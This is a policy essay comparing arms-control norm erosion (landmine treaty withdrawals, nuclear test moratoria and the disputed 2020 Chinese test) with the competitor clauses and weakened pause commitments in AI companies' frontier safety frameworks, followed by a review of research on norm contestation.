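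Russia's conduct doesn't explain everything Ukraine did, either. The suspension Ukraine declared in July 2025 could not excuse the transfer it had accepted in November 2024. Ukraine had also missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying its old stockpile, nearly four years before Russia seized Crimea.

### More casualties, for other reasons

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, published this November, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020. Civilians made up about 84% of them. The withdrawals cannot explain the high total, because the first three took effect on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland were still members when the year ended.

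The recorded total rose by 650 from the previous year's 6,279. Syria's count rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of Assad. That increase equals 90% of the worldwide rise. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had the most casualties of any country, 1,891, slightly fewer than the year before. If the withdrawals do lead to civilian deaths, those deaths will come after somebody lays the new mines, perhaps years after.

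### A test ban that never entered into force

The legal barrier to nuclear testing is weaker than the mine ban, which binds its members and has a procedure for leaving. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its members to test nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, but only once all 44 named countries have ratified it. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but nine of the 44 had not, including China, Russia and the United States.

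Governments rely instead on voluntary moratoria. The United States has observed one since 1992, and India and Pakistan declared theirs after testing in 1998. These moratoria have held impressively well for unilateral promises, and only North Korea has openly tested since 1998. For this century, *Fragile Consensus?* (Horschig, 2025) counts North Korea's six tests and at least 11 threats to test by various governments.

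The treaty forbids nuclear explosions, though, without defining them. The United States, Britain and France apply a "zero-yield" standard, under which a test may not start a self-sustaining chain reaction of any size. A reaction sustains itself if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. If the average is 0.9, the reaction shrinks to about 0.5% of its starting size after 50 rounds (0.9⁵⁰), and the experiment is subcritical. If it is 1.1, the reaction grows about 117-fold (1.1⁵⁰), and the experiment is supercritical. In what weapons scientists call a hydronuclear test, an experimenter lets the reaction become supercritical but stops it almost at once. Such a test may release no more energy than a few kilograms of explosive, which makes it very hard to detect from outside the tunnel.

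*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that all the governments that negotiated the treaty understood it to ban any supercritical reaction. But the moratoria are separate national promises with no common text. When the State Department accused Russia in 2019 of failing to keep its moratorium, it judged Russia by "the U.S. zero-yield standard", which left open whether Russia had ever promised to meet that standard.

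Russia denied the accusation, and Horschig found no definite evidence of a test in the public record, only new roads, storage facilities and tunnels at the Russian and Chinese test sites. The American think tank NIPP (2025) takes the charge more seriously. It quotes an American assessment that Russian experiments had improved the country's weapons, whether or not they met the zero-yield standard. Such improvements would be a reason to worry about Russian weapons, but they don't establish a breach, since the United States also learns a great deal from subcritical experiments that every reading of the ban allows.

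### Russia copies the American position

In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the test ban treaty. He said this put Russia on a par with the United States, and that Russia would not test unless the United States did. He was right about the parity, since the United States signed the treaty in 1996 but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and has not approved it since.

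Putin, like the states that left the landmine treaty, was pointing to an old fact. Russia had ratified in 2000, the year after the Senate's vote, knowing that the United States had not. The parity argument is still reasonable, since a country may not want to stay more committed than its main rival indefinitely, and the immediate legal change was small because the treaty was not in force. But the states that left the landmine treaty had watched Russia invade a neighbour, while Putin could not point to a new American test. Horschig suggests another motive. Russia's nuclear signalling seemed most severe when its advance in Ukraine was slowing, which makes the withdrawal look more like pressure on the West than preparation for a test.

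Other governments objected. In 2024, the European Union proposed that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "strongly regret" the step and call on Russia to keep its moratorium (VCDNP, 2026). It could not propose much more because Russia had gone back to being a signatory, the same status the United States had held for 27 years.

### An order to test "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said he didn't want the United States to be the only country that doesn't test. The implication that other countries were testing was wrong if he meant open tests, since only North Korea had conducted any in the previous 27 years. For three months the administration did not explain whether he meant explosions and, if so, of what size.

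In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*, delivered in Geneva on 6 February, DiNanno (2026) said Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria. DiNanno accused China of conducting an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The claim was now about hidden explosions rather than open ones, so it was no longer plainly false, but outsiders could not easily check it.

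China called the accusation a pretext for American testing, and the timing gives that suspicion some support. Trump's officials reportedly discussed a nuclear test on 15 May 2020, five weeks before the alleged Chinese one, and Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) describes the idea as a way to gain leverage in arms control talks. But the accusation wasn't invented to justify a test, because the State Department had been voicing concern about Chinese activity since 2019, under presidents of both parties.

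Putin responded to the order by asking his officials for proposals on possible preparations. He repeated that Russia would keep to the ban but would have to reply in kind if the United States or another treaty member tested. A conditional promise like this can deter a rival from testing first, but it relies on each government knowing what the others are doing. If one wrongly concludes that a rival has tested, restraint can end even though nobody had broken it. Suppose three governments each promise to test only if another does, and each has a 2% chance a year of wrongly concluding that a particular rival has tested. That makes six chances for error every year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one within a decade is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. These numbers are invented, and a real government would think hard before acting on a suspicion.

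### What the instruments recorded

The claim about 22 June 2020 has been examined more closely than any other in the test ban dispute. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, although the treaty isn't in force. Floyd (2026) replied in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, on the day of the accusation, that the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion. China's ambassador in Vienna promptly cited this as a refutation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

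It was not one, because the network reliably identifies only tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Eleven days later Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below that threshold, and the data could not show what had caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, also found a small signal from the region. Liang reports that the signal had strong compression waves, as an explosion's would, but that NORSAR warned an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

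The United States says that China muffled the test by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, puts the signal at the equivalent of about five tons of conventional explosive. A 2012 study by the US National Academies found that decoupling in hard rock, like that at China's test site, might shrink the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A five-ton signal could therefore come from a decoupled test of 100 to 200 tons. It could equally come from an undisguised five-ton blast or an earthquake.

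According to the same study, a test above 100 tons could help weapons designers improve and validate implosion designs, while one barely past the critical point would be useful mostly for safety checks and a few simple designs.

The US government may have more evidence than it has published. Weitz mentions satellite imagery, traces of radioactive material, intercepted communications and informants as possible further evidence, and governments have good reasons not to reveal informants. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. Outsiders know only that the signal was real, that there is a plausible way to conceal a test, and that the United States had ordered tests of its own before publishing the details of its charge.

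Even if the accusation is right, it doesn't by itself justify American testing. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that every test, even a hydronuclear one, helps to check that weapons are safe and reliable. But tests would help other countries in the same way. The United States has already conducted more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's known 45, so if everyone resumed, China would probably learn more. Deterring further cheating is a better reason to respond than the need for more test data.

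### Whether proof made a difference

| Claim | Had the accused state accepted the rule? | What outsiders could establish | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia lays antipersonnel mines in Ukraine | No | True, with extensive documentation | Five states left the treaty and Ukraine declared a suspension |
| The United States never ratified the test ban | It signed, but did not ratify | True, on the public record | Russia withdrew its own ratification |
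| Russia conducted supercritical tests | It had a moratorium, perhaps on a looser definition | No public proof | Washington cited it for the order to test |
| China tested on 22 June 2020 | It signed and had a moratorium | A tiny seismic event of unknown cause | Washington cited it after giving the order |

The strength of the evidence did not reliably predict the strength of the response. The well-documented claims about Russian mines and American ratification led to formal legal steps, while the two unproven claims helped justify a presidential order. Verification could hardly have changed that order, because Trump gave it three months before his government named a date that anyone could check against seismic records.

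It is harder to say whether doubts about the evidence have held back an actual test. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that ten months after the order, the UN's disarmament chief still spoke of testing as something that might resume. The absence of a test could mean that the norm is working, or it could reflect the time needed to prepare one. The United States has planned on needing six to ten months for a simple test, but two to three years for a fully instrumented one from which its scientists would learn much. Counting from October 2025, the instrumented test would come between late 2027 and late 2028.

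Horschig concluded in April 2025 that the norm persisted, partly because most threats had been conditional or come from former officials. She noted that the new administration had made no official threat, and that its nominee to run the weapons complex had told senators he "would not advise testing". Six months later a sitting president gave the order, so that part of her evidence no longer holds. But DiNanno still called the alleged tests violations and spoke of restoring responsible behaviour, which leaves the ban's validity mostly intact and makes the dispute about who broke it first. Williams and Horschig argue in *House of Cards?* that the norms against testing nuclear weapons, using them and helping them spread depend on one another, so weakening one could set off a cascade.

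The treaty provides for on-site inspections and other ways to settle accusations like these, but nobody can use them until it enters into force. The United States has long cited doubts about verification as a reason not to ratify, but by not ratifying it helps block the inspections that might resolve those doubts. China has not ratified either, so it also helps block inspections while demanding that the world believe its denial.

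By the autumn of 2026 the United States was looking for other ways to check. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October that it had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test. Five days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites. Such visits would not require the treaty or any country's ratification. They would probably come too late to show what happened in June 2020, but they could make the next accusation easier to check.

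## Competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks

Putin promised that Russia would not test a nuclear weapon unless the United States did, which made Russian restraint depend on what Moscow believed about the United States. Some AI companies' frontier safety frameworks include a similar condition, called a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones.

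A company that uses a competitor clause keeps its word, because it published the exception in advance. The clause may help a policy survive, since a company that feels trapped by its promises can delete them. But the exception applies during a race, when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety, and outsiders may be unable to check whether a rival did what the company claims.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

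In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The eight commitments included testing models before release, guarding model weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting what the models could and couldn't do. None of the companies promised to stop building a model that proved too dangerous.

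The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry's current frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant mid-2023, the promises would cover nearly every later model from these companies. If it meant the frontier at any given time, they would not cover the models of a company that stays slightly behind the leader.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted four later signatories and twelve companies with published policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the twenty signatories had therefore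 not published one a year and a half after the summit.

The Seoul text made no exception for careless rivals, but it let each company choose its own risk threshold. A company can therefore take rivals into account by counting only marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the risk medium or lower with safeguards in place. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), dropped the low and medium ratings. OpenAI may now release a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rules already let OpenAI bring a dangerous model's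 rating down to medium by adding safeguards. For the most dangerous capabilities, rated "Critical", OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The competitor clause was new. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, such as biology or cybersecurity, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

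These conditions are stricter than any the United States attached to its interpretation of the missile regime. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful, because critics would know when to object. The confirmation is weaker, because OpenAI's own staff would do it and no outsider has to agree that the rival defected. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

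The promise to stay more protective than the rival also has a weakness, because the least careful company sets the standard. Suppose four companies have safeguards worth 8 out of 10, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 2. All four could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the fifth. The condition about overall risk should stop them, but each company that lowers its safeguards adds to the existing danger, which makes it easier for the next to argue that its own contribution would be small.

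Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without anyone invoking the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other developers' protections. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but allows itself to summarise or redact it.

The clause immediately drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework's test for acceptable risk does not mention rivals' safeguards. The older framework remains in use alongside it, so the competitor clause remains one of OpenAI's voluntary commitments.

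### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level of capability before it had adequate protections. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

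Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The difference is clearest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports that outside experts review. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

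In an appendix to its safety framework, Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard that a rival shows to be affordable, though it may not delay to do so.

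Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, a rival is two months behind, and nobody outside the rival knows how well it protects its systems. Anthropic has no clear lead and no strong evidence that all its competitors are safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this may be the usual situation. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

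OpenAI and Anthropic therefore put the burden of proof in opposite places. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has defected, while Anthropic promises to delay for safety only if it can confirm that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful.

The promises to delay also depend on the term "highly capable". Anthropic defines it as AI that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress, roughly by doubling the pace. In July it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which is sensible. But under that definition, AI could do much of a company's research without triggering the promises if something else was slowing progress.

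Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

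However, Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation it was responding to "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty also acted before the emergency they feared, though they could cite Russia's invasion of a neighbour.

Anthropic said in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic's description of its earlier policy as binding regardless of what other developers did is therefore slightly too strong. It had a competitor clause six months before OpenAI did, and replaced it with something broader.

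The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Strictly, Anthropic withdrew a commitment, since it had always called the policy a living document and there is no public evidence that it had reached a point where the old rules required a pause. But the withdrawal needed only the approval of Anthropic's board, in consultation with the trust that helps oversee the company, and people who relied on the old commitment had little time to argue against the change. Under the current policy, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, whereas a country leaving the Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice.

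### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April, covers competitors in its ordinary assessment of whether a model is safe to release, not in a separate clause. If another company's public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker protections, Google DeepMind considers its own release "less likely to materially increase risk." It may also accept lower security for its model weights if that matches the security of similar models elsewhere. It calls its recommended security levels "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to announce when a rival's weaker safeguards have affected a decision.

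Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, contains no explicit competitor clause and in one respect depends less on rivals than the 2025 version did. Under that version, Meta mainly assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model can hardly do if a competitor offers the same help. Meta now assesses whether the model would "substantially contribute", which it could do regardless of what competitors offer.

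Meta also changed its response to the highest level of risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". It will continue development only if it can keep catastrophic risks within acceptable levels, but it limits some security measures for the highest risk level to what is "commercially practicable". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the test, but less so of what happens when a model fails it.

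The framework xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June does not mention competitors when it sets out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable. xAI promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. On paper, this promise is less conditional than Anthropic's policy, although xAI itself judges whether the risks are acceptable.

| Company and version | Stated role of rivals | If evidence about rivals is unclear |
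|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones | Its safeguards stay in place |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It promises to delay if it is clearly ahead or all close rivals are safe | It has made no promise to delay |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weaker protections elsewhere reduce the risk it assigns to a release | It judges the release on other factors |
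| Meta, April 2026 | No explicit role | No stated effect |
| xAI, June 2026 | No explicit role | No stated effect |

No company appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to announce it, and no such announcement is known. Anthropic wrote as recently as July that the situation it feared had not arisen. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, which could give weight to a rival's poor safeguards in an internal assessment without disclosing it.

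Companies have changed their policies more readily than they have used the exceptions in them. Within a year, OpenAI added its competitor clause, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and Meta replaced "Stop". None of the three disputed the validity of the norm that catastrophic risks call for safeguards, but they all reduced what they promised to do about those risks. Anthropic cited other companies as its reason.

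### How false alarms end restraint

A company could invoke a competitor clause in good faith and still be wrong about its rival. Suppose five companies each hold back as long as they believe the others are doing so, and in any quarter each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has defected. The figures are invented, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one company makes this mistake in a given quarter is

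1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

Shared restraint then lasts an average of 1 ÷ 0.226, or about 4.4 quarters, a little more than a year. As with the nuclear test moratoria, it can end without anyone cheating, because once one company relaxes its safeguards by mistake, the others can correctly say that a rival has defected.

Now suppose that an outside laboratory checks each suspicion before anyone acts and catches half of the mistakes. Each company's error rate falls to 2.5% a quarter, and the chance of at least one false alarm becomes

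1 − 0.975⁵ = 11.9%.

With one imperfect check, restraint lasts about 8.4 quarters on average, nearly twice as long as without it, and the chance that it survives two years rises from 13% to 36%. That is a large gain, but the arrangement would still probably collapse within two years.

In practice, the companies' errors would overlap, because they hear the same rumours and read the same leaks. If all five always erred together, the chance of a false alarm would be only 5% a quarter, and restraint would last 20 quarters. The model also leaves out actual defections, which an outside laboratory might expose sooner.

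OpenAI's clause covers both models a rival has released and models it is still training, but the first kind of defection is easier to detect. OpenAI can test a released model's safeguards directly, much as anyone could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A model in training inside another company is more like the suspected Chinese test, where outsiders have only faint signals.

Anthropic's policy can fail without any false alarm. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, all of them careful, and each quarter it has an independent 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each one. It will have strong evidence about all four in only 66% (0.9⁴) of quarters. In the other third, its promise to match them doesn't apply, even though all four are careful.

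### Studies of what companies have done

False alarms would be rarer if outsiders could easily see which companies were keeping their promises. Attempts to measure this have relied heavily on what companies publish, and none has directly tested whether a company would pause when its policy required it to.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers graded companies in six domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades, with Mistral last. The grades cover safety practice broadly, and the institute is an advocacy group. Still, xAI's failing grade shows that the absence of a competitor clause reveals little about a company's overall approach to safety.

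*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. The study assessed the companies' written commitments, so a company could keep all of them and still score badly.

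Only one of these studies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored compliance with those commitments. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, but a rival reading the same public record couldn't tell either, and could easily mistake their silence for a broken commitment.

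### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the large-scale first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay is the best evidence against the view that competition always wins. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

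Nine months after refusing to promise a pause regardless of what others did, Anthropic chose a short one, which nothing in the competitor appendix appears to have required. Amodei did not claim that Anthropic had a commanding lead or that its rivals had all proved themselves safe. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

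Outsiders can't easily verify the delay, because they don't know when pretraining would otherwise have begun. It also doesn't bind anyone in the future. But reassigning staff and losing time is a greater sacrifice than issuing a statement of principle, and Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September.

By Anthropic's own reasoning, one company that waits while others keep going can do little to slow the whole field. But the delay's stated purpose was to make the next Claude model harder to steal and better aligned, and outsiders can't judge whether it achieved that before the model exists. The delay counts against the stronger claim that a careful company can't wait, because Anthropic judged that it could wait six weeks.

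### Does restraint hand the frontier to careless companies?

The case for competitor clauses starts from differences in safety between companies. If Anthropic stopped for two years, the companies still building the most capable models would include some with much worse safety grades. Anthropic would have less revenue, less influence on regulation and no frontier models to test its safety methods on. A mid-2026 report, summarised by Fudan University, reached a similar conclusion about a laboratory pausing alone and favoured a joint pause by leading laboratories in several countries, with effective verification.

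This argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents or misalignment. A person who wants help making a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so if three capable, unprotected models are already available, a fourth adds little risk. But each new system can also cause an accident or turn out to be misaligned, whatever other systems exist. Suppose every poorly controlled system has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Three such systems carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, and a fourth raises it to 7.8%, an increase of almost 2 percentage points.

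Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this distinction. It lists rivals' weak protections as something the company considers when assessing the misuse of a released model, but not when assessing the risk that a model will escape human control. OpenAI's clause covers all its tracked categories, including AI that improves itself. OpenAI would still have to find that lowering its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it should rarely be able to find that for self-improving AI.

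Critics also answer the claim that careful companies must stay ahead by noting that any company can believe it is the careful one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote their terms with some less responsible competitor in mind, and a company that relaxes its safeguards because of such a competitor gives the others the evidence they need to do the same. thezvi reports outsiders asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

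Anthropic would reply that a promise nobody can realistically keep protects no one, and that honest limits are better than a pledge it expects to abandon. This is a persuasive reason not to promise a pause of unlimited length, but a less persuasive reason not to promise any fixed pause. Anthropic could have committed in advance to a delay of six weeks, or another period short enough to keep it near the frontier, whenever its safeguards fell behind.

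## What decides whether a norm survives evasion

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but it still says that dangerous AI needs strong safeguards. The United States still calls the missile regime important, though it no longer applies the strictest category to large drones. Both reduced what a commitment required without attacking the idea behind it. To explain why some norms recover from being weakened this way and others don't, researchers look at what people argue about, who settles the argument, and how quickly the world around the norm is changing.

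### Disputes about a case and disputes about the norm

An application dispute is about whether an accepted norm covers a particular case, while a validity dispute is about whether anyone should follow the norm. A government that says the Geneva Protocol doesn't cover tear gas is disputing how the Protocol applies. If it said that armies should be free to gas each other, it would be disputing the Protocol's validity.

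Deitelhoff and Zimmermann regard application disputes as normal and sometimes useful. One of their examples is the responsibility to protect, a commitment UN members made in 2005 to act when a state fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. After a cyclone hit Myanmar and its military rulers refused foreign help, France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the commitment. Other governments rejected the idea, and the dispute made the commitment more precise by clarifying that it doesn't generally cover natural disasters.

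The ban on commercial whaling fared worse. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade. But the argument later moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified, and by 2013 some observers thought both the ban and the commission were close to collapse.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compares six contested norms. Four are contemporary: the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium and the duty to prosecute international crimes through the International Criminal Court. The other two are historical and concern the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy vessels. The researchers collected data on these disputes and did extensive qualitative coding, which means reading statements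 and sorting them into categories.

Research has found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers attacked the validity of a norm's core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only how the norm applied, as long as that dispute did not become permanent. A permanent dispute over application is harmful because people lose track of what the norm requires, so they can't recognise a violation, let alone condemn it.

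In the four contemporary cases, whether a dispute moved on to the norm's validity depended on how fair the international institutions' procedures were thought to be. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) examines two of the contemporary disputes more closely. African governments began to contest the duty to prosecute after the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's sitting president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009. The court and the UN Security Council were unresponsive to their criticism, and the challenge became more radical and spread across the continent. The American challenge to the torture ban in the early 2000s did not spread. Lesch and colleagues partly credit the UN Committee against Torture, an expert body that kept channels for argument open.

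The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about procedure, since its officials objected mainly to a private supplier setting the limits. If companies resemble international institutions in this respect, that objection threatens restrictions on use more than a dispute over whether a certain drone counts as autonomous would, because it applies to every restriction any supplier might write.

The finding has two weaknesses as a guide to prediction. First, it sets no threshold for how long a dispute must last to count as permanent. The argument over tear gas ran from at least 1969 until the 1993 convention, which bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare, and an observer in 1985 could reasonably have called it permanent. Second, causation may run partly the other way. Lesch and colleagues note that powerful actors may attack a norm's validity from the start because they expect to be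 able to change it and worry less about being shamed. An open attack could then be a sign that a norm has weak defenders as well as a cause of its decline.

Lesch and colleagues warn that some disputes over how a norm applies conceal a deeper challenge to it or gradually weaken it. The American interpretations of the missile regime in 2020 and 2025 were both arguments about how it applied, but together they removed most of the old restraint on selling large drones.

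### How norms disappear and why they rarely die

As Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarise it, Panke and Petersohn's *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012) traced erosion to active non-compliance that nobody punishes. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), Panke and Petersohn asked what happens once a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. They argued that the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A precise norm in changing surroundings dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new situation, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives, but its challengers narrow its scope.

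The missile regime fits this theory poorly. It had exact thresholds, the technology had changed, and the challenger was the most powerful member. Under the theory, the regime should have died, but the United States reinterpreted it instead. This was probably possible because only the thresholds were precise. The "strong presumption" against exports and the clause on national sovereignty left much room for interpretation. When a norm defines exactly what it covers but is vague about what members must do, a challenger can reinterpret those obligations.

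AI companies' promises fit the theory better. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons and Anthropic's promise to pause were both fairly precise commitments in a fast-changing field, and both companies eventually deleted them. The Seoul commitment to keep risks below thresholds that each company chooses is much vaguer, and a company can move its threshold without breaking the commitment. But a company that edits its own policy is both the challenger and the defender, so the theory's comparison of the two sides' strength hardly applies.

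Panke and Petersohn also found that challengers usually try to renegotiate a norm when it belongs to an international regime or organisation, and stop complying when it doesn't. The United States argued its case at nine meetings of the missile regime before acting alone. Companies have no comparable body where they must argue for changes, which may be one reason they rewrite their policies so readily.

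Percy and Sandholtz argue that researchers declare norms dead prematurely because they measure a norm's strength by compliance. In their account, a norm dies only when the activity it regulates disappears and the surrounding rules disappear as a result.

The two pairs disagree less than their titles suggest. Panke and Petersohn describe a vague norm with a narrower scope, which Percy and Sandholtz would call a modified norm. Neither pair would call it dead. Percy and Sandholtz's point about surrounding rules suggests that some AI commitments are more likely to survive than others. Humanitarian law can support a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons, and privacy rights can support a ban on mass surveillance. Safety frameworks have had less support from other rules, though laws in California and the European Union now require parts of what companies used to promise voluntarily.

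### Legal arguments that loosen a rule

Duroy (2026) argues in *When intelligence accountability backfires* that governments can harm a norm by justifying their conduct, even though the effort to justify it is usually a good sign for the norm. After the September 2001 attacks, leaks exposed many secret intelligence practices, and campaigners used courts and UN bodies to press liberal democracies to obey international law. These governments often kept the practices and defended them with legal arguments. Duroy calls this strategic legal justification and traces how it can weaken a rule, depending on what the government says and how others respond.

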